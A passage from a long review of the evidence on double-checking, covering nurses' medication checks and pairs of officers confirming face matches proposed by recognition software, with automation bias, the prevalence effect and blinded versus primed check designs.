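*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest direct test, in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. For each dose, the observers recorded what the nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a double check then compared these records with the children's charts to find errors.

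Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy told nurses not to share details with the checker beforehand, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. Even so, they almost never checked independently:

| Check on doses that required an independent one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

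For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means lower odds of an error with a double check. Before adjustment, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are so high because the researchers counted nearly any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

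This doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. If those rates are the shares of doses with an error, the confidence interval is compatible with about 61 to 75 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 71 per 100 without double-checking. The comparison group was also small, at 231 doses. Some errors, such as running an infusion at the wrong speed, can occur after the second nurse has left.

The study can't show whether independent checks work. The 36 independent checks were too few to analyse separately, so Westbrook and colleagues combined them with the primed checks. The study does show that a detailed written rule did not make the nurses check independently, even with observers watching.

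Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. For these 1,577 doses, double-checking was associated with fewer errors, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 when one nurse checked (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the optional double-checks were independent, so if the second nurse caused the improvement, primed checks can sometimes help.

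One possible reason is that a nurse who asks for help voluntarily often has a particular doubt, which gives her colleague a real question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't doing two things at once, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the drug carefully. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they couldn't adjust for whether a nurse thought a dose looked odd. If nurses mainly asked about doubtful doses, the study may underestimate how much the second check helped.

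Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, excluding the time spent looking for that nurse. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that the hospital used 133 nursing hours a day on required checks, at a cost of about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Trials with one nurse and two

An earlier review by Alsulami (2012) found only three quantitative studies of double-checking. Koyama and colleagues found 13, but rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which does not show that a second nurse makes no difference. Most of the direct comparisons they reviewed favour two nurses, although each has serious weaknesses.

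Kruse and colleagues ran the largest trial, published in 1992, on three Australian wards for older patients. Over 46 weeks, nurses gave 129,234 doses, and two wards switched between single and double checks. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse reduced errors by 29 percent, but prevented only one error in about 1,160 doses. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Kruse's team questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. The team counted errors from charts and incident reports, which miss many errors an observer would see.

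In a 2016 trial of 5,238 insulin injections, Modic and colleagues found fewer errors with double-checking, but the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for each nurse giving many injections. The comparison was also unfair because nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched medical records for errors in the other group. People leave out some of their own mistakes, so this probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

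Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know what there was to find. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses this way in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. Koyama and colleagues report that 9 percent of the pairs assigned to a single check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33 percent of those assigned to a double check. The figures for a wrong drug were 54 and 100 percent.

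The dose result could be due to chance, since it rests on two pairs in one group and seven in the other. The groups also prepared different drugs, insulin in the double-check group and the sedative midazolam in the single-check group, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Still, independent checks exposed both errors more often than primed ones did. Two-thirds of the double-check pairs missed the wrong dose, so a second nurse was not a reliable safeguard.

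### Experienced nurses gained, newer ones did not

Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, tested independent checks in a randomised study. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 simulations, each with two nurses. The nurses prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The sets contained planted errors, with 640 opportunities to detect one.

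Nurses detected 66.3 percent of the errors with single checks and 77.7 percent with double checks. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11 percent higher with two nurses (confidence interval 1 to 21 percent). Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

The average combines very different results for nurses with at least five years' clinical experience and those with less. The last column below is calculated from the single-check rates using the earlier formula for two independent checkers.

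| | Single check | Independent double check | Calculated for full effort and independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Early-career nurses | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Overall, the nurses achieved about half of the possible gain, as the pairs in the simulated chemical plant did. Experienced nurses came close to the full gain, while early-career nurses gained nothing. The early-career nurses' drop from 73 to 67 percent is small enough to be chance.

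The trial also measured social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses found alone with how many they found as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses found 26 percent more when checking alone. If that is a relative difference, a nurse who found 73 percent of errors alone found about 58 percent when she knew a colleague would check after her. The pair together found 67 percent, so the second nurse must have caught only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. This rough calculation suggests that the problem was partly loafing by the first nurse and partly a weak second check.

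It isn't clear why experience made such a difference. Early-career nurses were the better checkers when they worked alone, so a second person had less room to improve their work. Experienced nurses may have relied on habit when alone and become more careful when a colleague would check the same drugs. The trial included only 82 nurses, so another could find a smaller difference between the groups.

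Westbrook cites this trial when she argues for ending mandatory double checks, and writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure presumably describes each nurse individually, because a pair's combined detection rate was higher than a single nurse's. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a second checker needs the combined rate.

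### Loafing, haste and rank

Loafing is only one reason two nurses might sign for a wrong dose. They may also be in a hurry, or one may not dare to contradict the other. The 2026 trial gives the best evidence of loafing, because it compared nurses' individual results when they worked alone and when they were the first of two checkers. Most studies on real wards can't separate loafing from the other causes.

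Haste can ruin a check even if neither nurse relies on the other. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms, or because no colleague was available. In Sydney, nurses were more likely to complete a required double check at weekends. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses have less time and more trouble finding each other on busy weekdays. The Sydney nurses were also less likely to double-check when they used electronic charts, which both nurses must log into to sign, so recording two names can make people less willing to do the check.

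Trust is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues describe a qualitative study by van Stralen and colleagues in which nurses under time pressure chose to skip double checks when the risk seemed low or they felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This looks like loafing, since the nurses relied on each other, but it also saves scarce time for patients who need it more. With extra staff, these nurses might do the checks, but extra staff would help less with a nurse who has plenty of time and assumes her colleague will catch any mistake.

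A checker who has done the work properly can still stay silent because of rank. Koyama and colleagues cite qualitative studies in which junior nurses might not correct a senior colleague's mistake. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, there were also cases in which the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along. More effort would not have helped, because one nurse had already noticed that something was wrong. Having each nurse write down an answer before they talked might have preserved the doubt.

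Checkers can also miss errors without being idle or afraid. In 2005 Toft and Mascie-Taylor described what they called involuntary automaticity, in which people perform a familiar check without consciously attending to it. For example, one nurse reads out "morphine, two milligrams" and the other answers "yes", as they have done hundreds of times before. Toft and Gooderham explain in *Involuntary automaticity* that the mind recognises the routine and applies its usual rules automatically. The nurses don't realise this has happened, so they can miss an error and still firmly believe the dose is safe. Heavy workloads, strict time limits and stress make this more likely.

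If nurses miss errors because checking has become automatic, telling them to take more responsibility may do little, since they already think they are checking. Changing the task might work better. For example, a nurse who has to calculate and write down a number can't complete the check by saying "yes". But an observer can hardly tell automatic checking from social loafing.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error, but neither noticed it. They may have checked automatically or shared a misunderstanding of the order. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step, possibly because they were rushing in an emergency. The study had no comparison group of nurses checking alone, so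 these cases don't show whether the second nurse prevented any other errors.

### Which checks to keep

Some hospitals have stopped requiring the second nurse. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a unit that ended mandatory independent checks for high-risk drugs. According to Westbrook, data on 4,417 children over 40 months showed no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, but the researchers counted reported errors, and staff can't report a mistake that nobody notices. If the unit's nurses had checked as the Sydney nurses did, the checks it ended were mostly primed, so the result is weak evidence about independent ones.

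The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, wants hospitals to keep independent checks for selected high-risk drugs, arguing mainly that two people who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agrees with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are lacking, but does not accept this as a reason to abandon the practice. NursingCenter's (2019) summary of the objections notes that only seven of the 13 studies reviewed tested for a link with errors and only three distinguished independent checks from other kinds, so the review can't show that independent checks are ineffective.

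The institute's case is also stronger for rare disasters than for everyday mistakes. Koyama and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 4 percent of administration errors cause harm, and they acknowledge that their review could not measure how often a second nurse prevents a catastrophe. A check that could prevent a tenfold overdose of morphine may be worth a few minutes of a colleague's time even if it rarely finds anything, but checking a vitamin tablet probably isn't.

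Restricting the checks could also make them better. In comments to Halligan and colleagues, one English safety officer favoured a single check for ready-made intravenous drugs, so that staff would take independent checks of riskier drugs more seriously. But the 2026 trial only partly supports the institute's position. Independent checks caught more errors overall, but not among early-career nurses, who are most likely to want a second opinion. Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly thought independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

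*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with those that double-checked everything. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. This is weak evidence against selective checking, because there is no obvious reason why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none. More likely, the units differed in how readily they report errors, or some introduced checks for high-risk drugs after a run of mistakes.

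Double checks also serve purposes that error rates don't measure. All 82 English policies required them for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly to stop staff from diverting the drugs. A second person can deter theft without recalculating the dose. Many practitioners also see the check mainly as a way to share responsibility, according to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*. Sharing responsibility may comfort a nurse who worries about making a fatal mistake, but it is also diffusion of responsibility.

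English researchers plan to test what happens when hospitals drop routine double checks. Their study, listed in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026), is due to run in six clinical services at three hospital trusts from September 2026 to April 2028. Observers will record medication errors before and after the change. The researchers estimate that double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. The study has no randomised comparison group because it is meant to find out whether a full randomised trial is feasible.

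## How well do two people judge a face match proposed by a computer?

Two officers who check a face match have to compare the faces by eye, whereas a second nurse who checks a dose can recalculate it and compare it with the doctor's order. The second officer's value therefore depends on how well people can compare faces, and on whether the same faces mislead both officers.

### Matching strangers

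Almost anyone can recognise a friend in a poor photograph, but it is much harder to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger, even when both are sharp and there is no time limit. Average accuracy in laboratory tests ranges from 60 to 90 percent, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026). Half of the pairs in a typical test match, so guessing would give 50 percent.

People who match faces for a living aren't necessarily better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. On tests that used only photographs, they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but they weren't the ones with the most training or the longest service.

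### Why the computer's candidates are harder

Passport offices also search their databases for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from this task, which is close to a police search, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of these strangers with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't there.

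Untrained participants, mostly students, got 47.6 percent of the lists right. Passport staff who used the software every day got 48.1 percent. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, got 69.1 percent. Participants didn't know that half of the lists didn't contain the applicant, so someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent.

In an older test that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on only 30 percent of lists of ten faces. The photographs in that test were taken minutes apart, while the passport photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart. Ageing makes it harder to find the right person, but it can't explain why so many participants picked a stranger from lists that didn't contain the applicant. White and colleagues conclude that the software had found better lookalikes than a researcher could pick by hand from a small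 collection. A larger database makes the problem worse because it is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

In a later experiment, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (*Improving face identification with specialist teams*, 2018) gave 114 students shorter lists of four candidates with no time limit. The students accepted somebody from 20.8 percent of the lists that didn't contain the applicant. If all four faces were equally likely to be accepted, the students wrongly accepted about 6 percent of strangers, compared with the 1 percent assumed in the long-list illustration at the start. Faces further down a police list should resemble the suspect less, so the rate would probably fall as the officer scrolled.

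### What a second person adds

Several people can judge a face match separately and have their answers averaged. White, Burton and Kemp (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, tested this in four studies with a standard face test, and Balsdon and colleagues describe the gains as substantial. In Balsdon and colleagues' own experiment, students rated each candidate from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", and a computer averaged the ratings of randomly chosen students. On an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, individual students scored 0.873 on average, and the combined ratings of three students scored 0.941. Including more than eight students made little further difference.

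Balsdon and colleagues plot the result for two people without stating the number, but the other two figures give a rough estimate. Let z be the score converted to standard deviations of a bell curve, and let ρ be the correlation between two people's errors in their ratings. Then for n people

z(n) = z(1) × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

One student's score corresponds to z = 1.14 and three students' combined score to z = 1.56, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.3 between the students' errors. With that correlation, two people would have a z of about 1.42, or a score of 0.92, so adding a second person would give about 70 percent of the gain from adding two. If the students' errors had been independent, three of them would have scored about 0.98.

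The EU's rule requires both people to confirm the match, rather than averaging their ratings. If we apply the same estimate to yes-or-no answers, two students would both accept somebody from about 7 percent of the lists without the applicant, compared with 21 percent for one student. But they would both find a match in only about 59 percent of the lists that did contain the applicant, compared with 75 percent for one. The correlation r between their yes-or-no errors would be about 0.16, which is roughly "moderate" dependence in the nuclear handbook's terms. It is lower than for the ratings because a yes or no leaves out most of the detail on which two people agree.

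These estimates probably overstate how well real pairs would do. The students worked alone, and the computer formed the groups afterwards, so nobody could leave the work to a partner. The Berlin experiments suggest that people who know they have a partner would put in less effort.

In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) let people talk to each other. In four experiments, pairs were more accurate than individuals, mostly because they adopted the better partner's answer. When the task was difficult, both partners improved. Ritchie (2022), in *The pairs training effect in unfamiliar face matching*, explains that participants worked alone, then in pairs that had to agree on an answer, then alone again. Working with a partner also had a training effect.

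According to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), Dowsett and Burton's pairs did no better than their better member, or fell short of what two people with independent errors should achieve. If pairs gain mainly by following the better partner, a good officer gains little from discussing a match with a weaker one.

Some of the benefit may not need a second person. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that averaging several decisions by the same observer also improves accuracy. People are inconsistent, so a second look can correct a momentary misjudgment. Correcting errors that come from a lasting habit, such as paying too much attention to hair, requires someone who looks at faces differently.

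### When both have seen the computer's verdict

In the experiments described so far, the software chose the faces but did not indicate which one was right. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), students compared pairs of photographs and also saw a label for each pair, which was "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60 percent of the pairs and wrong for 20 percent.

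In one experiment, the researchers told 30 students that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully. When a pair showed two different people, the students got 70 percent right if it was correctly labeled "different" and 48 percent right if it was wrongly labeled "same". In another experiment, participants were told to ignore the labels, but accuracy still fell from 69 to 61 percent.

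Wrong labels did more harm once students had learned to trust the labels. In a third experiment, students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the test, and for part of it they got feedback after each answer on whether they were right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. That figure is uncertain because each of the 30 students saw only one wrongly labelled pair of this kind. Still, officers using a police system that is nearly always right would have much more experience from which to learn to trust it.

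Howard and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 376 volunteers, who compared 12 difficult pairs on paper. Some saw no verdict, while others saw one that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Without a verdict, volunteers accepted 19 percent of the pairs that showed different people. They accepted 25 percent of these pairs when the verdict was "same person" and 17 percent when it was "different people".

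The table shows what these error rates would mean if two people both had to confirm a match. The last two columns are calculated, the first assuming independent errors and the second assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the two people's errors.

| Pairs showing two different people | One person accepts | Both accept, r = 0 | Both accept, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no verdict | 19% | 4% | 8% |
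| Howard and colleagues, "same person" | 25% | 6% | 12% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, "unresolved" | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, wrongly labelled "same" | 52% | 27% | 35% |

In Howard and colleagues' data, two people who have both seen a wrong verdict still do better than one person who has seen none. In Fysh and Bindemann's data, they do only about as well as one person judging alone, so the wrong label cancels the benefit of the second person. The difference may come from how much people trusted the labels. Howard and colleagues labelled every pair "same" for some volunteers and "different" for others, so their labels were right only about half the time and deserved little trust. Real software deserves more trust, so Fysh and Bindemann's figures are a better guide to a police office, but they rest on only three pairs of each kind per student.

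Under the EU's rule, the checkers see only matches that the software has already proposed. Seeing a match proposed biases both checkers towards accepting it, even when it is false. This can happen even if they work in separate rooms and never learn each other's answers.

Howard and colleagues tested one possible explanation of Fysh and Bindemann's results, that the labels distracted people from the faces. The verdicts had no clear effect on how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching faces, but they changed how alike two faces had to look before volunteers answered "same". The volunteers seem to have examined the faces as well as before but required less resemblance, so an instruction to look harder may not help much. Requiring two confirmations partly compensates, because a pair that must agree is stricter than either member alone.

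Verdicts attributed to a person influenced the volunteers as much as those attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 percent) than said they distrusted computers' ability (8 percent). A second checker who can see the first one's answer may therefore be influenced toward the same verdict by both the computer and the first checker.

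### Real algorithms and uncertain people

Unlike those two studies, Carragher and Hancock's five experiments from 2022 used verdicts based on a real face recognition system, with some changed to errors. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people improved with the help of a system that was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they did worse than the system would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and failed to correct its mistakes.

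Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found the same with 129 participants. Each pair of faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent but stayed below the system's 92.3 percent. They relied on the system more when they had less time.

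When the system was wrong about a pair, seeing its verdict made people less accurate. Participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 138 of 774 judgments. They did so a third of the time when they had been guessing, but only 7 percent of the time when they had answered "definitely". Two checkers are likely to be unsure about the same difficult faces, so both may switch to the wrong answer on the same case, even if each decided before seeing the verdict.

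*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, in which the system erred either on pairs that people find easy or on pairs they find hard. People who had its help did no better overall when its errors fell on the easy pairs, where a person might be expected to catch them, as the former security officer in Reno claimed to do.

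In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues used the unaltered output of a system that made no errors on their photographs. They told participants that the system had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on earlier pairs. No participant reached 100 percent accuracy, though anyone could have done so by copying the system's answers.

Some participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", while others also saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and were told that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Both groups became equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but those without the score were more inclined to answer "match". Those with the score changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold. Showing a score that people understand may therefore be safer than showing the verdict alone, despite the National Academies' warning that scores can bias reviewers.

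All of these experiments tested one person at a time with a machine's verdict, so the figures for two people are calculations that leave out any effect the checkers have on each other.

### When false matches are rare

People miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25 percent of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 percent when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. Other researchers have found the effect among professionals too.

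A second checker sees mismatches just as rarely as the first. If the two people's errors were independent, about 6 percent of mismatches would get past both of them when mismatches are common, and about 25 percent when they are rare. This is a fourfold increase, although each person's own miss rate only doubles.

The problem could be worse for the second checker, who often sees only the matches the first has accepted. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed matches, the first checker cut the share of false matches from 20 percent to about 5 percent. When the first checker is careful, the second sees long runs of correct matches and has more reason to expect the next match to be correct.

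The officer who first goes through a list has the opposite problem, because almost every face on it belongs to the wrong person and the officer may get used to answering "no". White and colleagues mention an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, so passport staff can look through hundreds of lists without a true match.

Telling people that mismatches are rare doesn't remove the effect. Mueller and colleagues' participants knew that about 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches. Those who saw only the system's yes-or-no verdicts still leaned strongly towards "match" within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict. The researchers suggest that border officers might resist this bias better because they know the harm a missed impostor can do.

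### Blurred pictures and other people's faces

Adding a second person can't make up for detail missing from a picture. Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, asked people to compare sharp photographs with increasingly coarse ones, like those from security cameras. Accuracy fell as the pictures got coarser and was close to guessing for the coarsest. If two people each guess, saying "yes" half the time, together they confirm a quarter of the false matches and a quarter of the true ones. The second person halves the number of wrongful confirmations but also halves the correct ones, so a confirmed match is no more likely to be true.

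Covered faces may have a similar effect. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people followed the algorithm more when the faces were masked. Two checkers who can see less of a face would both rely more on the same algorithm.

Even with good photographs, some pairs of faces mislead most people. In a trial run of Mueller and colleagues' test, the share of people who judged a pair correctly ranged from 23 to 97 percent, depending on the pair. On the hardest pair, which 77 percent got wrong, two people picked at random would both be wrong about 59 percent of the time. Separate groups of participants agreed closely on which of the 16 mismatched pairs looked most alike, with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation between people and the algorithm on these pairs was at most 0.43. A second human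 therefore seems likely to share more of the first one's mistakes than the algorithm does. However, 16 pairs is a small sample, and two individual officers would agree less than the groups did, because group averages even out individual differences.

People tend to be worse at matching faces of another ethnic group, so a police force could try pairing officers from different ethnic backgrounds. Nobody tested such pairs in these experiments.

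Accuracy depends on more than the checker's ethnicity. In White and colleagues' passport test, participants got 52.3 percent of the lists right for non-white applicants and 48.1 percent for white ones, a comparison the researchers hadn't planned. They suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. In a police database where one minority is overrepresented, the software might find the closest lookalikes for that group.

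### What competence would have to mean

Years of service are poor evidence that a deployer's checkers have the competence the AI Act demands. In White and colleagues' study, individual passport officers and examiners scored from 20 to 85 percent, and their accuracy was unrelated to length of employment. Training certificates may be little better evidence, since *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by about 6 percent or not at all.

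Choosing people by their test scores works somewhat better. Balsdon and colleagues gave students several face tests and picked those who scored well above average. A week later, these students got 77.9 percent of the candidate lists right, compared with 70.5 percent for all the students. The best predictor was the same candidate-list task with different faces, which correlated at 0.60 with the later result. Two standard face tests correlated at 0.46 and 0.41, and a questionnaire about the students' own ability did as well as the weaker test. Job applicants would have more reason than students to exaggerate in such a questionnaire.

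Adding checkers helps even when they are selected for skill. Averaging the judgments of three unselected students helped more than selecting better individuals, and three selected students together did best, with a score of 0.963.

A single score may also hide what kind of mistake someone makes. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability with faces, while forensic examiners usually have extensive training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) found both groups highly accurate. But super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and tended to answer "same person", while examiners were slow and favoured neither answer. In the passport test, too, the examiners picked the wrong face less often than others, which is useful for a rule meant to stop false matches, though they missed the right one just as often.

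When a computer averages two people's ratings, one who says "match" too readily can offset one who says it too rarely. This doesn't happen under the EU's rule, because the stricter person decides nearly every case. Two officers who both lean towards "match" give the least protection, even if each has an excellent overall score. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with each other more than super-recognisers did. This is reassuring if they agree on correct answers, but a deployer would also want to know how often they make the same mistake.

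Competence also depends on time. The seven examiners still got 31 percent of the lists wrong, but they had only 18 seconds for each, and their usual work is slow and detailed. An office that hires examiners but gives them only seconds per case may lose much of the benefit of their skill.

A convincing test of competence would use lookalikes chosen by the deployer's own software and pictures as poor as those in its cases. It would record wrong acceptances separately from missed matches. Some of the false matches should be shown with a high confidence rating, because an officer who can tell two strangers apart unaided may still accept them as the same person when the software rates them as a match.

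## Should the second checker see the first answer?

If a second officer reads the first officer's note, "match, same scar," before looking at either face, the note could sway the second officer's judgment. People in Howard and colleagues' experiment followed another person's verdict about as readily as a computer's. But the note could also point to a real scar that the second officer would have missed. The office has other options besides showing or hiding the first answer.

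| Design | What the later person sees before answering | How the case ends |
|---|---|---|
| Countersigning | The first person's record, but not necessarily the photographs | The second person signs |
| Primed check | The photographs, the machine's proposal and the first answer | The second person agrees or objects |
| Check blinded to the colleague | The photographs and the machine's proposal | The office compares two answers |
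| Check blinded to the colleague and the machine | The photographs, without score, rank or label | The office compares two answers |
| Consensus | Everything, including the other person's reasons | The two talk until they agree |
| Arbitration | Often both earlier answers, and only in disputed cases | A third person decides |

Even if the second checker can't see the first checker's answer, both still see the AI's output, so their agreement partly reflects its influence on them.

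Hiding the machine's proposal as well removes that cue, but the checker also loses the machine's help. In the robot experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the marks led students to most of the defects. An office could show the proposal to only one of the two checkers. In a face search, the second officer might get the probe image and a shuffled set of faces, without scores, and pick one or none. The software would still have chosen the faces, so the lookalikes would remain.

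The second checker can also infer the first answer from the fact that a case was forwarded. If an office forwards only confirmed matches, the second officer knows that the first one said yes, even if the screen hides the verdict. Breast screening largely avoids this because the second reader looks at nearly every woman's mammograms, whatever the first reader thought. A police office could do the same, or mix some rejected pairs into the second officer's queue.

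### Working first or second

The Berlin researchers who found loafing among people working side by side in a simulated chemical plant later studied people who check one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants did three jobs at once, including quality control of chemicals, which they did either alone or as the first or second member of a team.

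In one experiment, the second person did not see the first person's ratings, and neither reduced their effort. In the other, the second person saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner and checked much less. These participants didn't put the saved effort into the parallel job they did alone, so they weren't just shifting attention to where it was needed more. The first person, whose ratings a colleague would see, worked as hard as someone working alone. Even so, teams in both experiments checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person did.

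Cymek then repeated the comparison but gave participants only one task. They searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among decoy Fs. One image in ten contained an E. As in the robot experiment, the images stayed blurred except under the mouse pointer. A coloured frame warned anyone who took longer than about nine seconds per image.

The first of these experiments was blinded and had 60 participants. The second had 57, and its second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but actually came from the experimenters. The marks were correct and complete until the last quarter, when they stopped, leaving nine targets for the second inspector to find. The last row of the table is calculated from the results of people working alone.

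| | Blinded: targets found | Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Both together | 71% | 67% |
| Calculated: two people at the solo rate, independent misses | 64% | 59% |

The differences between individuals could be due to chance, but the teams' advantage over one person is too large for that. In the blinded experiment, the teams found 71 percent, close to the 73 percent that the members' own detection rates would give if their misses were independent. By the earlier formula, the correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. So two people who don't slacken and can't copy each other may come close to the engineer's ideal, at least when they are looking for something unambiguous like an E.

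First and second inspectors differed more when the marks were visible. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was clearly larger than chance. It may be due as much to first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their work as to second inspectors trying less hard. That would fit the earlier finding that people who expect individual feedback stop loafing.

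The visible-marks experiment never required a second inspector to reject a colleague's mistake, the situation that matters most for a face match, because the scripted partner placed no false marks. Real first inspectors placed almost four each. The team scores also combine the results of two people who never saw each other's work. These scores show that a slightly less careful second inspector still finds targets the first one missed, but not whether that inspector would have accepted a false mark, which is the error the EU's rule is meant to prevent.

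### A partner's reputation

The scripted partner was nearly perfect, which seems to be partly why second checkers relax. According to the same summary by Cymek, people in an experiment by Conte and Jacobs who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, concluded that being part of a backup system can strengthen or obscure a person's accountability. People who felt more accountable spent longer and were more accurate.

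Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied the same question with simulated inspections in which people looked for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component. First inspectors who knew that someone would repeat the job did as well as people working alone, although she had expected them to slacken. In another experiment, she told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced, expecting them to relax. Bertović reports that they performed better instead, while Cymek's summary of the experiment reports no difference in the defects found.

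The probable reason is that the "experienced" predecessor had found only 66 percent of the defects. The second inspectors could see the gaps, and this influenced them more than what they had been told. This supports letting the second person see the first answer, but only where mistakes are easy to recognise. Anyone who looks at the right spot can see a missed crack, but a wrong "match" may not be so obvious.

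### Doing the task again

Hiding the first answer also means the second person has to produce an answer, when they could otherwise approve the "2 ml" or "match" they were shown.

*Check It* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) measured how large this difference can be in a clerical task. In the study, 38 students checked 680 typed entries, some of which contained planted errors, against the original paper sheets. One group compared the screen with the paper by eye. A second group retyped everything, and the computer flagged any mismatches. A third group looked at the screen while an experimenter read the paper aloud.

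| Method | Average number of errors left in 680 entries |
|---|---|
| Typing everything again | 0.47 |
| Listening while someone reads aloud | 1.14 |
| Comparing by eye | 12.42 |

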